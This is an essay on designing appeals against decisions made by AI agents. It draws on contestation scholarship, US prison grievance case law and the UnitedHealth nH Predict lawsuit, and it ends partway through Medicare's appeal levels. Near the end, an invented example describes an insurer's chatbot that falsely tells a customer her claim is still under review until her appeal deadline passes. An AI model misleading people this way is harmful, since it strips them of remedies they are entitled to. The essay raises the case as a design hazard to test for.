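# Appeals against decisions made by AI agents: how to design remedies that work

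## What an appeal against an AI decision has to achieve

An appeal asks for a decision to be reviewed. Courts, benefit offices, insurers and online platforms all hear appeals. Companies and public bodies now let artificial intelligence (AI) refuse insurance cover, remove drivers from ride-hailing apps, delete posts, close accounts and turn down refunds. The person affected usually gets a link or a form for objecting.

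Suppose an airline cancels Ruth's flight, and she claims $600 from her travel insurer. The insurer handles such claims with an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or data, and makes or triggers decisions about people along the way. The agent reads her form, looks up the flight in a database, compares the entry with the policy and sends her a refusal because the flight departed. But the agent matched her claim to the previous day's flight, which had the same number and did depart. The insurer is the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the AI system and answers for its decisions.

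Ruth wants to contest the refusal, meaning to challenge it as wrong. Contestation differs from algorithmic recourse, a machine-learning term for telling people what they could change about themselves to get a different result. A bank offers recourse when it advises a refused borrower to pay down a credit card and apply again. Recourse doesn't help Ruth, because nothing about her needs to change. An explanation isn't enough either. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that work on algorithmic accountability has confused explaining a decision with letting people challenge it, and that a person can have a perfect explanation and no way to contest the decision. Ruth already has an explanation, that the flight departed, but she still needs to see the database entry.

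If Ruth writes to the insurer's complaints desk, she is asking for internal review, which is reconsideration by the organisation that made the decision. External review is reconsideration by an independent body such as a tribunal, a court or a certified dispute body. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about an organisation and can usually recommend a remedy but not order one. External reviewers differ in what they may examine. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which borrows from administrative law, distinguishes merits review, where the reviewer asks whether the decision was right on the facts, law and policy, from judicial review, where a court asks only whether the decision-making process was lawful. If a public body had refused Ruth, a judge might have found the process lawful and left the wrong date uncorrected.

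Courts are a poor place to start an appeal against decisions made in bulk. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) warns that leaving these appeals to the courts would overwhelm a system already under pressure. So people mostly appeal first within the organisation, and in some areas the law requires them to complete that internal appeal before they can sue. This rule is called exhaustion, and courts can waive it where the internal appeal would be futile.

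The last term, remedy, means what the person actually receives, soon enough for it to matter. Ruth does not have a remedy until the $600 is in her account, even if she has a letter agreeing that she was right.

### Three purposes and one reluctant host

The obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes an economic argument for appeals on this basis. People who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was wrong. If they start the appeals, society can use that knowledge at low cost, because the higher tribunal hears only some cases. This may be better than spending more on the quality of every first decision. Ruth fits the model well, since she was at the airport and knows the airline cancelled the flight.

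An appeal also gives a person a hearing, which can matter even to someone who loses. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on research into procedural justice, which finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority explains itself clearly and is neutral and respectful. An institution could abuse this finding by supplying a courteous reviewer and changing nothing. To guard against this, Abiri asks for impartial review and for remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it.

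Appeals should also improve future decisions. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that adjudicators who expect an appeal against a bad decision will try to avoid making one, so the benefit arrives even when nobody appeals. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on contestability in government AI, points out that a challenge to one decision can also uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. With an AI agent, learning from appeals looks more promising than deterrence. The prospect of a reversal does not deter software, so a reversal has to have consequences for the operator or reach an engineer who then repairs the date-matching. If the insurer just pays Ruth and closes the file, next month's passengers will get the same refusal. The prospect of appeals can even make first decisions worse, since an operator who counts on appeals to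 catch mistakes may take less care.

The operator handles all of this and pays for it. Ruth's appeal takes up staff time, and if she wins, the insurer also has to pay out $600. A wrong refusal that nobody appeals saves the insurer the payout. Public bodies can have the same incentive. In October 2013, Michigan introduced an automated system called MiDAS for unemployment claims, under a state law that imposed large penalties for fraud. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reports in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that the agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million, and that roughly 85% of the 40,195 claims the algorithm tagged as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015 were not fraudulent.

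An operator focused on this quarter's costs will prefer few appeals and cheap ones, because the staff time and payouts cost money now, while any savings are uncertain and come later. Those savings can be large enough for appeals to pay for themselves. Stewart argues that letting people test decisions shows organisations defects they would otherwise miss and lowers their exposure to lawsuits.

### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

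In *The Right to Contest AI*, the American legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the law should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions. The right would bind private companies as well as the state. It would be modelled on due process, the principle that an authority must give people notice and a fair hearing before or after it takes something from them, and adapted to the speed and volume of automated decisions. When they wrote, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already let people contest certain fully automated decisions, and Brazil's data protection law let them request a review.

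A right to contest can take very different forms, and Kaminski and Urban sort them along two axes. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) gives a close account of both. On the first axis, a contestation *rule* spells out the details in advance: what notice the person must get, how to complain, how long each side has. A contestation *standard* merely states that there is a right to contest and leaves the procedure to later decision-makers, public or private. The second axis concerns grounds. *Procedural* contestation gives people a process without necessarily tying it to any particular right, whereas *substantive* contestation also lays down the grounds on which a challenge can rest. Crossing the axes yields four archetypes, here applied to Ruth:

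| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The insurer must give reasons, accept complaints for 60 days and answer within 30. No law defines a wrong refusal. | The same deadlines apply, and the insurer must pay if the airline cancelled the flight. |
| **Standard** | Ruth "may contest" the refusal. The insurer works out how. | Ruth may contest an "unreasonable" refusal. Somebody later decides what that means and how she proves it. |

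Under these definitions, the American law on disputed card charges, which Kaminski and Urban study, belongs in the rules row. Regulation Z sets the deadlines, and Redo's guide for merchants, *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*, lists them. A cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the error to dispute a charge. The card issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. The cardholder does not have to go to the merchant first, which irritates merchants but removes a stage at which people might give up.

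The GDPR's right to contest is much closer to a standard. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) criticises European guidelines for leaving open what the process should look like, and quotes Kaminski's doubt that a company whose interests differ from its users' will provide adequate process and fair results. That worry seems right for the bottom left-hand corner of the table, where the party that writes the procedure also has the most to gain from a bad one.

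But detailed rules aren't enough, because an insurer can meet every deadline with a form letter. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can break down: the person gets no reason, gets a reason but no evidence to test it, has evidence but nowhere to take it, finds a forum with no criteria for winning, or wins and sees no correction. A procedural rule about notice and time limits deals with the first and third. The fourth calls for substantive grounds, and the fifth for a duty to put things right. On the second, the lack of evidence, *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* would go further and place the burden of proof on the operator, so the insurer would have to show that Ruth's flight left.

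### The case for regulating the system instead

Most American proposals of the time were instead for audits and impact assessments, which examine a system as a whole, often before anyone uses it. Some of the serious arguments for this approach are also arguments against individual appeals.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) finds no general justification for a right to have a human decide, and proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The essay in Psyche applies the idea to appeals. Research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 suggests that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. Appeals also take time and confidence, which wealthier people have more of. Suppose an algorithm predicts exam grades and favours rich schools. Richer families will lodge more of the appeals, some will persuade a fallible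 reviewer to raise a correct grade, and nobody will appeal against a grade that was too high. The system could end up less accurate and less fair than it began. Huq would prefer a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to examine how often the tool errs, who bears the errors, and whether the designer could have done better with the best available technology.

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about social media. It argues that the most important moderation decisions are made before any individual case arises, and that correcting errors one at a time is too slow and reactive a way to govern them.

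Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, divides worries about algorithmic decisions into three kinds. Instrumental worries are about bad results such as error and bias, dignitary worries are about treating people as objects without autonomy, and justificatory worries are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. Kaminski argues that systemic regulation can do a lot about bad results, but only individual rights can fully address the other two kinds. *Binary Governance* also argues that regulation worked out between agencies and companies fails unless the public and the people affected can hold it to account, so the two approaches need each other. *The Right to Contest AI* likewise calls for an individual right in addition to regulation in advance.

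This is persuasive, but it doesn't answer Huq's point about accuracy. How far that point applies depends on the kind of mistake. Meehl's finding concerns prediction, and a reviewer who second-guesses a predicted grade has no fact to check, whereas Ruth's reviewer can check whether an aeroplane took off. Even the Michigan numbers are weaker evidence against human involvement than they look. People working with MiDAS wrongly found fraud about 44% of the time, which is dreadful but about half the algorithm's rate. An audit might well expose the date-matching fault, but Ruth would still be $600 short unless somebody reopened her file.

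Individual objections sometimes change the system itself, too. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI, cites the British students who forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels, the exams for university entrance. But they did it by joint pressure, which an ordinary appeal form doesn't allow. The distributional objection also still holds. If only a few of the people with good cases appeal, and those few are the best equipped, the right to contest does little for everyone else.

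### How many wrong decisions get put right

How much an appeal channel achieves is a matter of multiplication:

*share of wrong decisions remedied = appeal rate among the wrongly refused × chance of reversal × chance that the operator carries the reversal out*

Suppose Ruth's insurer refuses 10,000 claims in a year and 2,000 of the refusals are wrong. (These numbers are invented.) Of those 2,000 people, 240 (12%) appeal, and reviewers reverse 192 (80%) of their refusals. The insurer then pays in 70% of the reversed cases, so about 134 people get their money. That is under 7% of the people it wrongly refused, even though reviewers decided 80% of their appeals correctly.

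Because the factors multiply, each one caps the total, and improvements are worth very different amounts:

| Change to the channel | People helped | Share of the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 6.7% |
| Reviewers reverse every wrong refusal they see | 168 | 8.4% |
| The insurer carries out every reversal | 192 | 9.6% |
| Both of these | 240 | 12.0% |
| Only the appeal rate changes, from 12% to 24% | 269 | 13.4% |

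Doubling the appeal rate helps more people than perfecting everything that happens after the appeal. About 89% of the 2,000 would have to appeal to help even half of them, if the other two factors stayed the same. No voluntary form is likely to get that many people to appeal. This is a point in favour of Huq's audits, or of operators reopening similar cases without waiting for more appeals once one has exposed the fault.

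The last factor, whether the change is carried out, is the easiest to forget because a reversal seems to settle the matter. Pi and colleagues advise people who contest AI to treat carrying out a promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure after the first victory. Stewart gives the example of a bureau that admits an error but does not update the record.

Compulsory stages reduce the numbers further. If there are three and 60% of people continue at each, then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, are left at the end. In the insurer's case, if we make the harsh assumption that nobody wins before the final stage, 52 of the 240 who appeal reach it, 41 win and 29 receive their money. That is about 1.5% of the 2,000. This can happen even if no single stage is outrageous. Some dropping out is healthy, because a clear reply at the first stage can convince people that the refusal was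 correct. It is a problem when people with good cases leave because they are ill, busy or broke.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Operators and their critics both like to quote the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes in whole or in part. It would measure the error rate across all decisions only if the people who appealed were a random sample of the people refused and the reviewers made no mistakes.

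In the insurer example, before any extra stages are added, 240 wrongly refused people appeal, but some of the 8,000 rightly refused people will appeal too. If 3% of them do, that adds another 240 appeals, and if reviewers mistakenly reverse 10% of those, that adds 24 reversals to the 192 correct ones. The insurer now has 480 appeals and 216 reversals, an overturn rate of 45%. A critic could claim that nearly half of the refusals were wrong. The insurer could reply that about 98% were sound, because appeals overturned only 216 of 10,000. Neither figure gives the true error rate, which is 20%.

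In symbols, let *w* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* and *b* the appeal rates among the wrongly and the rightly refused, and *r* and *f* the chances of reversal for each group. Then

*overturn rate = [w·a·r + (1 − w)·b·f] ÷ [w·a + (1 − w)·b]*

Suppose *b* rises from 3% to 10%, perhaps because the insurer adds a large "appeal" button to its refusals and this prompts more appeals only from people who were rightly refused. The overturn rate then falls from 45% to about 26%, even though the AI agent's decisions are the same. The overall appeal rate misleads in a similar way. When *b* is 3%, the overall rate is 4.8% (480 out of 10,000), but the rate among the wrongly refused, which is what matters for remedies, is 12%. An operator can calculate the overall rate from its own records, but it can't calculate the rate among the wrongly refused without finding out which refusals were wrong.

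We can't assume that the overturn rate is biased in a known direction. If Shavell is right that losers know when a decision was mistaken, appeals will cluster on the mistakes and the overturn rate will exceed the error rate. If the people who appeal are those with money and confidence, as Huq expects, appeals may cluster on other decisions.

Court records have the same problem in a stronger form. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people challenging the decision succeeded in 101 of 109 where they had at least some access to the evidence, and in 1 of 11 where they had none. Stewart says this association almost certainly reflects selection effects, and does not conclude that access wins cases. The sample leaves out confidential arbitrations and administrative appeals, 17 of the 28 cases without access were still running, and disputes that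 nobody took to a lawyer or a regulator could not be counted.

To find the error rate, an independent reviewer has to reconsider a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. In a sample of 400 from Ruth's insurer, the reviewer would find about 80 wrong refusals. The insurer could then check how many of those 80 people had appealed and how many had been paid.

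## Prison grievances and the rule that internal appeals come first

Losing people between stages of an appeal does more harm under an exhaustion rule, which lets nobody skip a stage. Britain has such a rule for many benefit claims. In the United States the rule is strictest for prisoners, and their lawsuits have forced judges to decide when an internal appeal is real enough to be required. Prisons differ greatly from travel insurers, but a prison, like Ruth's insurer, writes the appeal procedure, hears the appeal and may save money if the appeal fails.

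### Why courts make people wait

In *McCarthy v. Madigan* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for exhaustion. The legislature put the agency in charge of the programme, so the agency should have the chance to apply its expertise and correct its own mistakes before defending them in court. Exhaustion also saves the courts work, because an agency that fixes its error removes the need for a lawsuit, and even a failed appeal may leave a record of the facts that helps the judge. Both reasons make sense in Ruth's case, since a clerk with access to the flight database could settle in minutes a question that a court would take months to reach.

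Requiring an internal appeal first makes much less sense when that appeal cannot work, and judges have made exceptions for three such situations. People need not wait for an agency that has no reasonable time limit (in one case the wait could have been ten years), or when waiting would itself do irreparable harm. They also need not appeal to a reviewer who has no power to help. Students trying to integrate a school, for example, did not have to complain first to a superintendent who could only ask the Attorney General to bring a lawsuit. The same is true if the reviewer is biased or has already decided. The Court had excused a prisoner from a process that ended with the Attorney General, because the Attorney General had already argued that the prison applied its rules correctly. Courts still use exceptions of this kind outside prisons, as in the UnitedHealth case over Medicare refusals.

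John McCarthy, a federal prisoner in Kansas, sued for money over his medical care after a back operation. The prison system's grievance procedure did not offer money. It gave prisoners 15 days from the incident to try an informal solution and file a written complaint, then 20 days to appeal to the regional director and 30 to appeal to the general counsel. The Court decided that McCarthy had "everything to lose and nothing to gain" from the procedure and let him sue. It said the deadlines were likely to trap an inexperienced prisoner without a lawyer. A prisoner could get an extension for a "valid" reason, but the officials who judged the reason might be the ones he wanted to sue.

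Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed about the money but not about the deadlines. He wrote that courts had excused people from procedures that made them wait too long, so it was strange to excuse them from one that made them move too quickly, when short filing deadlines help an agency to decide fast. He was only partly right, because a deadline for the complainant starts the process sooner but doesn't make anybody answer. Colorado's prisons, for example, have given prisoners 5 days to bring a final appeal and the official who hears it 45 days to respond.

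### Congress removes the exceptions

McCarthy won because Congress had not required federal prisoners to exhaust internal remedies before suing. In 1996, after a sharp rise in prisoners' lawsuits, Congress enacted the Prison Litigation Reform Act (PLRA), which bars any federal suit over prison conditions until the prisoner has exhausted "such administrative remedies as are available".

The PLRA replaced a much less strict 1980 law, under which a judge could pause a state prisoner's case for up to 90 days while the prisoner tried the grievance system, but only if the system met minimum standards. Honick (2015), in *It's "Exhausting"*, lists these standards, which included time limits for written replies, priority for emergencies, protection against reprisals, and review by someone outside the prison's direct control. Congress dropped all of them, so prisons could insist that prisoners use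 the grievance system first without showing that it was adequate.

The Supreme Court read the new law strictly in *Booth v. Churner* (2001). Timothy Booth, a Pennsylvania prisoner, said that guards had assaulted him and denied him medical attention. He filed a grievance, lost at the first step and went to court instead of appealing. He sought money and a transfer to another prison, but once he had been moved, only the claim for money remained, and the grievance system could not award money. The justices ruled unanimously that he still should have finished the grievance process. They reasoned that the duty to exhaust applies to procedures, whatever relief they offer, and that Congress had deliberately deleted the word "effective", on which McCarthy's victory had partly depended. The prison only had to be able to take some action on the complaint, such as moving an abusive guard.

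The prison officials defended this result by arguing that some people who start out demanding money are satisfied when somebody listens and changes something. The argument is better than it first sounds, because it matches the procedural justice finding above. It may well be true of some prisoners, but Booth had to go through the procedure whether or not it was true of him.

Five years later, in *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court considered missed deadlines. Viet Mike Ngo had complained that a California prison had shut him out of religious and other programmes. The prison rejected his grievance because he filed it about six months after the restriction began, and the limit was 15 working days. Ngo argued that he had exhausted his remedies because none were left. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the PLRA requires "proper exhaustion", which means taking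 every step the prison offers, in the right way and on time. Otherwise, a prisoner who wanted to avoid the grievance system could file late, be rejected and go to court.

This turns the prison's internal deadline into a deadline for the lawsuit. If the same rule applied to Ruth and her insurer allowed 15 days, she would lose her right to sue on the sixteenth day, even if the airline's records clearly supported her. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that a state could not lawfully pass a statute giving prisoners 15 days to sue over their federal rights, and he doubted that Congress had meant to let prison officials set such a limit by regulation. Ngo's lawyers also warned that prisons would now deliberately design procedures that prisoners would fail to follow correctly. The majority called this speculative. It thought officials who want order have good reason to run a system that prisoners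 trust, and it left open what courts should do if some officials did not run one.

### Ross v. Blake and the meaning of "available"

The Court returned to that problem in *Ross v. Blake* (2016). According to Shaidon Blake, a Maryland prisoner, two guards were moving him to a segregation unit in June 2007 when one of them, James Madigan, punched him four times in the face and then hit him again. The other, Michael Ross, held him throughout. Blake reported the assault the same day, and a senior officer referred it to the prison system's Internal Investigative Unit. After a year the unit condemned Madigan, who resigned to avoid being fired, and made no findings about Ross.

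Blake sued both men, and a jury awarded him $50,000 against Madigan. Ross, unlike Madigan, raised the defence that Blake had never filed a grievance with the warden. Blake replied that he thought the investigation took the place of one. A federal appeals court accepted this, holding that "special circumstances", including a reasonable mistake about the rules, could excuse a prisoner's failure to file.

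The Supreme Court rejected that exception. Justice Kagan wrote that judges may make exceptions to doctrines they created, but not to a rule that Congress made mandatory. Excusing reasonable mistakes would also have brought back the old requirement that procedures be "plain", which Congress had repealed.

But the PLRA covers only remedies that are "available", and the Court took that word seriously. A remedy is available if a prisoner can actually use it to get some relief. The Court described three situations in which a procedure exists on paper and fails this test:

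- The procedure is a **dead end**. Officials cannot give any relief, or they consistently refuse to. A handbook might send complaints to an office that says it has no power to consider them.
- The procedure is too **opaque** to use. Some way to get relief exists, but no ordinary prisoner could find it or follow it. This is a high bar. If the rules have several reasonable readings, the prisoner is supposed to err on the side of exhaustion.
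- Officials **thwart** the prisoner through trickery, misrepresentation or intimidation.

Blake had a decent argument that the grievance process offered him no remedy. His lawyers had gone through other prisoners' lawsuits and found that wardens routinely dismissed grievances when the investigative unit was looking into the same incident, some using a rubber stamp made for this. Maryland's lawyers admitted that the stamp existed and could not find one case in which a warden had considered such a grievance on its merits. Yet a few prisoners had ignored the warden's refusal, appealed up the chain to the state's Inmate Grievance Office and received a proper ruling there. The justices found this perplexing and asked why the handbook did not mention it.

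The justices sent the case back to the lower court with three questions, which FindLaw reproduces in full. Could the standard procedure have given Blake any relief? If so, could an ordinary prisoner in his position have known how to use it? And had officials kept prisoners from using it through threats, game-playing or misrepresentation, either across the system or in his case? Blake's suit could proceed if the answer to either of the first two questions was no, or if the answer to the third was yes.

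A prisoner with one stamped form knows that he was refused, but he can't tell from it that everybody else got the same stamp. Blake's side found the pattern only because somebody collected the forms, and that lesson matters for any appeal system.

### Who decides whether the appeal was blocked

If officials can defeat a lawsuit by showing that the prisoner never completed a grievance, it matters a great deal who decides what happened to the grievance. *Real Laws from Imagined Facts* (Goto, 2025) follows one such dispute from Michigan. Kyle Richards, who sued with two other prisoners, alleged that Thomas Perttu, the manager of his prison unit, had sexually abused him, torn up his grievances about the abuse and threatened to kill him if he filed more.

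At a hearing before a magistrate judge, Perttu had to prove that grievance procedures were generally available and that the prisoners had not completed them. The prison's own records supplied most of the proof. The prisoners then had to prove that Perttu had blocked them from doing so. The judge did not believe their witnesses, and the court dismissed the case.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Richards by five votes to four. SCOTUSblog's *Perttu v. Richards* reports the holding that a jury must decide an exhaustion dispute when it is intertwined with the merits of a claim that carries a right to a jury. Law360's *Justices Say 'Exhaustion' In Prisoner Suits Is A Jury Question* reports that both the exhaustion defence and the prisoner's First Amendment claim depended on whether Perttu had destroyed the grievances and retaliated. In a dissent quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Additional opinions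 from Wednesday, June 18*, Justice Barrett objected that the PLRA does not mention juries and that the majority had inferred a right from that omission.

The ruling is narrower than it may look, because a judge can still decide a dispute that is only about whether a form arrived on time. To show the difference, Goto gives an earlier case in which a left-handed prisoner said guards had broken his left arm and that he therefore could not fill in the grievance form. How badly they had hurt him mattered both to his claim and to his excuse. But a jury doesn't solve the problem of proof either, because a prisoner whose complaint was thrown away has no copy to show the jurors.

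### What the grievance figures show

Prisoners often have very little time to file a grievance. In 2006, nine states had deadlines of five days or fewer for a first grievance, and 29 had deadlines of fifteen days or fewer, according to figures from the *Woodford* dissent repeated in *We're Tired* (Smith, 2022). Local jails can set even shorter deadlines, such as the 48 hours allowed by Covington County Jail in Alabama. That jail also told people to try an informal request first but set no deadline for staff to answer it, so a prisoner who waited for a reply could lose the right to complain.

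The states defend their systems as quick and simple. When Ross appealed to the Supreme Court, the State of West Virginia and 38 other states filed a brief supporting him, which sets out the procedures of five states. The timetables look like this:

| State | Time to raise the complaint | Time to bring an appeal | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 15 days | 5 days | 45 days |
| Colorado | 30 days | 5 days | 135 days |
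| Michigan | 2 working days informally, then 5 days to file | about 10 days | 120 days |
| Florida | 20 days | 15 days | 110 days |
| Texas | 15 days | 15 days | 100 days |

The brief also reports how often prisoners took their grievances further. In 2014, West Virginia's prisoners filed 10,244 grievances and appealed 4,070 of them, about 40%. In Texas the figure was about 26%. Maryland's wardens received around 20,193 formal complaints in 2013. About 2,452 of these went on to the Commissioner of Correction and about 2,321 to the Inmate Grievance Office. Maryland prisoners filed 489 federal petitions about civil rights or prison conditions in roughly the same period.

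The states take these falling numbers as a sign that the procedures work. They say prisoners stop appealing "presumably" because they are satisfied or decide that the complaint isn't worth pursuing. The states' conclusion depends on that assumption, and the brief does not give the number of grievances that officials upheld. Appeals could be few because the prison put every complaint right or because the process wore prisoners out.

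In Maryland, roughly 88% of complaints stopped with the warden, but about 95% of those that reached the Commissioner went on to the next stage. These are yearly totals, so they don't follow the same people exactly. The Commissioner's stage seems to have satisfied hardly anyone, yet it was compulsory and added another deadline that prisoners could miss.

Courts dismiss many prisoners' suits for failure to exhaust internal appeals. The brief reports that from January 2014 to September 2015, Maryland's federal court dismissed, in whole or in part, about 53% of the prisoners' civil rights suits in which the state raised this defence and the court ruled on it. The share of all prisoner suits dismissed on this ground must be lower. The figure also doesn't show how many of the dismissed claims had merit, because the court didn't decide that question.

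The rule blocks some claims that look serious. Smith describes a case in which a guard beat a child in custody. The child's mother could not sue because the child had not filed a grievance within two days.

### The argument over strict exhaustion

On paper, the states' procedures are better than their critics' descriptions suggest. Forms are usually one page long, and most of the five states let prisoners correct and refile a defective grievance. Florida can discipline or dismiss staff who obstruct a complaint, and Colorado requires a written response within three working days when somebody's life or safety is at risk. In West Virginia, prisoners can treat a missed staff deadline as a refusal and move on to the next stage, a rule that is easy to adopt and would improve many customer service departments.

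The states also argue that early complaints produce better evidence, since officials can question witnesses who still remember what happened. They warn that an exception for confusion would backfire, because every prisoner who missed a step would claim to be confused, and prisons would respond by lengthening their rules to prevent every possible misunderstanding.

Critics answer that the people running the procedure have the wrong incentives. Honick points out that prisoners often have to submit grievances to the same officials they may later sue, and that those officials can end the case by finding a procedural fault. Goto gives an example from Arkansas, where the prison system started requiring specific details in the first grievance while forbidding prisoners to attach extra pages. Goto considers Michigan's system friendlier than most, but in the Michigan case Richards and his two fellow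 plaintiffs had not properly exhausted any of their roughly 45 claims. Richards had taken one grievance through all three steps, but he sued before his last appeal was answered. The policy was ambiguous about whether he had to wait, and the court decided that he did.

Goto also takes up a complaint by the law professors Justin Driver and Emma Kaufman that the Supreme Court describes prisoners in whatever way helps the state. When prisoners wanted better law libraries, the Court said most were too poorly educated to use them, but when prisoners miss a grievance deadline, it assumes they can follow the rules.

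The critics are mostly right about deadlines. Whether someone can meet a short deadline is a poor guide to whether they have a good case. Somebody in hospital with a broken jaw is more likely to miss it than somebody with a complaint about the food. The states argue that evidence should be fresh, which is a good reason to encourage early complaints but doesn't explain why a late one should end the matter for ever. In Blake's case, the prison heard about the assault on the day and investigated for a year, so it had most of what exhaustion is supposed to provide. The states reply that Blake never started a grievance and at one point asked for the investigation to be closed. Even so, it is hard to see what a form to the warden would have added if the warden was going to send it back.

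The 1980 law was more sensible because it let an institution insist on hearing complaints first only if its procedure met certain standards. Congress dropped that condition because lawsuits kept rising. According to Smith, though, much of the rise came from growth in the number of prisoners, who were not suing at an unprecedented rate.

### Three questions for any appeal channel

The Court wrote its tests of availability to decide which prisoners may sue, but they also make good questions for anyone designing or inspecting an appeal channel. The version below adapts the tests to automated appeals and is not a statement of the law. The examples are invented.

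**Can the reviewer change the result, and does that ever happen?** Suppose Ruth's insurer gives appeals to a second AI agent that can read her file and write a sympathetic letter but can't correct the flight match or release a payment. Her appeal is a dead end. It would also be one if the agent could pay but was instructed to trust the flight database in every case. An inspector could test for this by submitting some refusals that are known to be wrong and checking whether the agent changes any of them. A low overturn rate wouldn't prove that the appeal is a dead end, since the first decisions might have been good. An appeal channel should also meet a higher standard than *Booth* set, because an apology may count as "some relief" but Ruth needs a reviewer who can pay her $600.

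**Can an ordinary person find the appeal and complete it?** Imagine that the refusal email invites Ruth to reply, the app has a "get help" chat, and a separate page has a dispute form. Only the form counts as an appeal, and the deadline is 15 days. Ruth explains everything to the chatbot on the second day and learns on the twentieth that she never appealed. Under *Ross*, a court might well call her mistake reasonable and still hold her to the deadline. A designer has no reason to be so harsh. The insurer could treat any message that objects to the decision as an appeal, and it could ask fifty customers to try to file one and count how many succeed.

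**Does anything the operator does stop people from appealing?** The chatbot might keep telling Ruth that her claim is "still under review" and that she needn't do anything yet, until the deadline has passed. The Court's words, such as "machination" and "intimidation", suggest a person with a motive, so they may not clearly cover an AI agent that gives out wrong information without anyone at the insurer having planned it. The harm to Ruth is the same either way, so the test should be the effect, not the intention. She would also face Richards's difficulty over proof, because the insurer holds the chat log. She should get a dated copy of every exchange as it happens, before anyone has a reason to get rid of the log.

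## Medicare Advantage denials and the nH Predict lawsuit

Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, usually have to finish a series of appeals before they can sue over refused care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let a group of patients and bereaved families skip the rest of that series in their lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest insurers in the privately run part of Medicare. The plaintiffs said UnitedHealth had used a forecasting tool, nH Predict, to refuse care and had then made it almost impossible to finish an appeal.

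These insurers reverse most of the refusals that patients appeal. This is consistent with the accusation, because most refusals can still stand if patients appeal few of them.

### How a private plan approves care

More than half of Medicare beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so, within limits, the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. Insurers hold spending down partly through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor or hospital to get the plan's approval before treatment starts. Once a patient is in a nursing facility, the plan also conducts continued-stay reviews to decide whether to keep paying.

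The lawsuit concerns skilled nursing facilities, where people go to recover after leaving hospital. Medicare covers a stay only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can't in practice get it anywhere else. Someone who could manage with a therapist visiting at home doesn't qualify. Doctors can reasonably disagree about whether a patient meets this test, so it is harder to check whether a refusal was correct than whether Ruth's flight took off.

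UnitedHealth gives the work to naviHealth, a contractor that one of its subsidiaries bought in May 2020. UnitedHealth Group's court brief, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), describes the steps. A care coordinator, who might be a nurse or a physical therapist, collects the patient's records and can approve care but can't refuse it. If the coordinator isn't sure that Medicare covers the stay, the case goes to a medical director, a doctor who can refuse care. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

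### Two accounts of nH Predict

nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and forecasts, among other things, how long the patient will stay. It makes a prediction and takes no action of its own, so it is much simpler than an AI agent. The two sides disagree about what naviHealth's staff did with the forecasts.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2025), the patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended. They also allege that employees had to follow the tool's rigid criteria or risk losing their jobs.

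UnitedHealth denies this. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, as saying the tool is "used as a guide" to what help a patient may need. According to UnitedHealth Group, only medical directors refuse care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators have not used it for prior authorisation since May 2023, but they use it during a stay to plan the patient's discharge and help set the date of the next coverage review.

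Using forecasts to set review dates could affect the number of refusals, even if UnitedHealth is right about who makes them. If the forecast is 16 days, a coordinator may schedule the review for around day 16. A doctor still makes the decision, but a patient who recovers slowly will face it at an earlier stage of recovery than one who recovers at the usual speed.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) raised similar concerns in a July 2026 letter to the company. Its earlier inquiry had found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing more than doubled in the two years after the purchase of naviHealth, and had documented ways insurers' staff may have been under pressure to follow machine recommendations. The timing suggests a link between the purchase and the rise in refusals, but UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor and a new tool together, so the timing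 doesn't show which of them caused the rise.

### Four levels of appeal

When coverage of a stay is about to end, the facility gives the patient a notice. The patient receives a detailed explanation only after appealing, so people have to decide whether to appeal before they have seen the full reasons. The appeal then has four levels:

1. A Quality Improvement Organization, an independent outside body, reviews the plan's decision.
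2. If it upholds the refusal, the patient can ask the same organisation to reconsider.
3. An administrative law judge hears the case.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council holds a final hearing. A patient who loses here can go to federal court.

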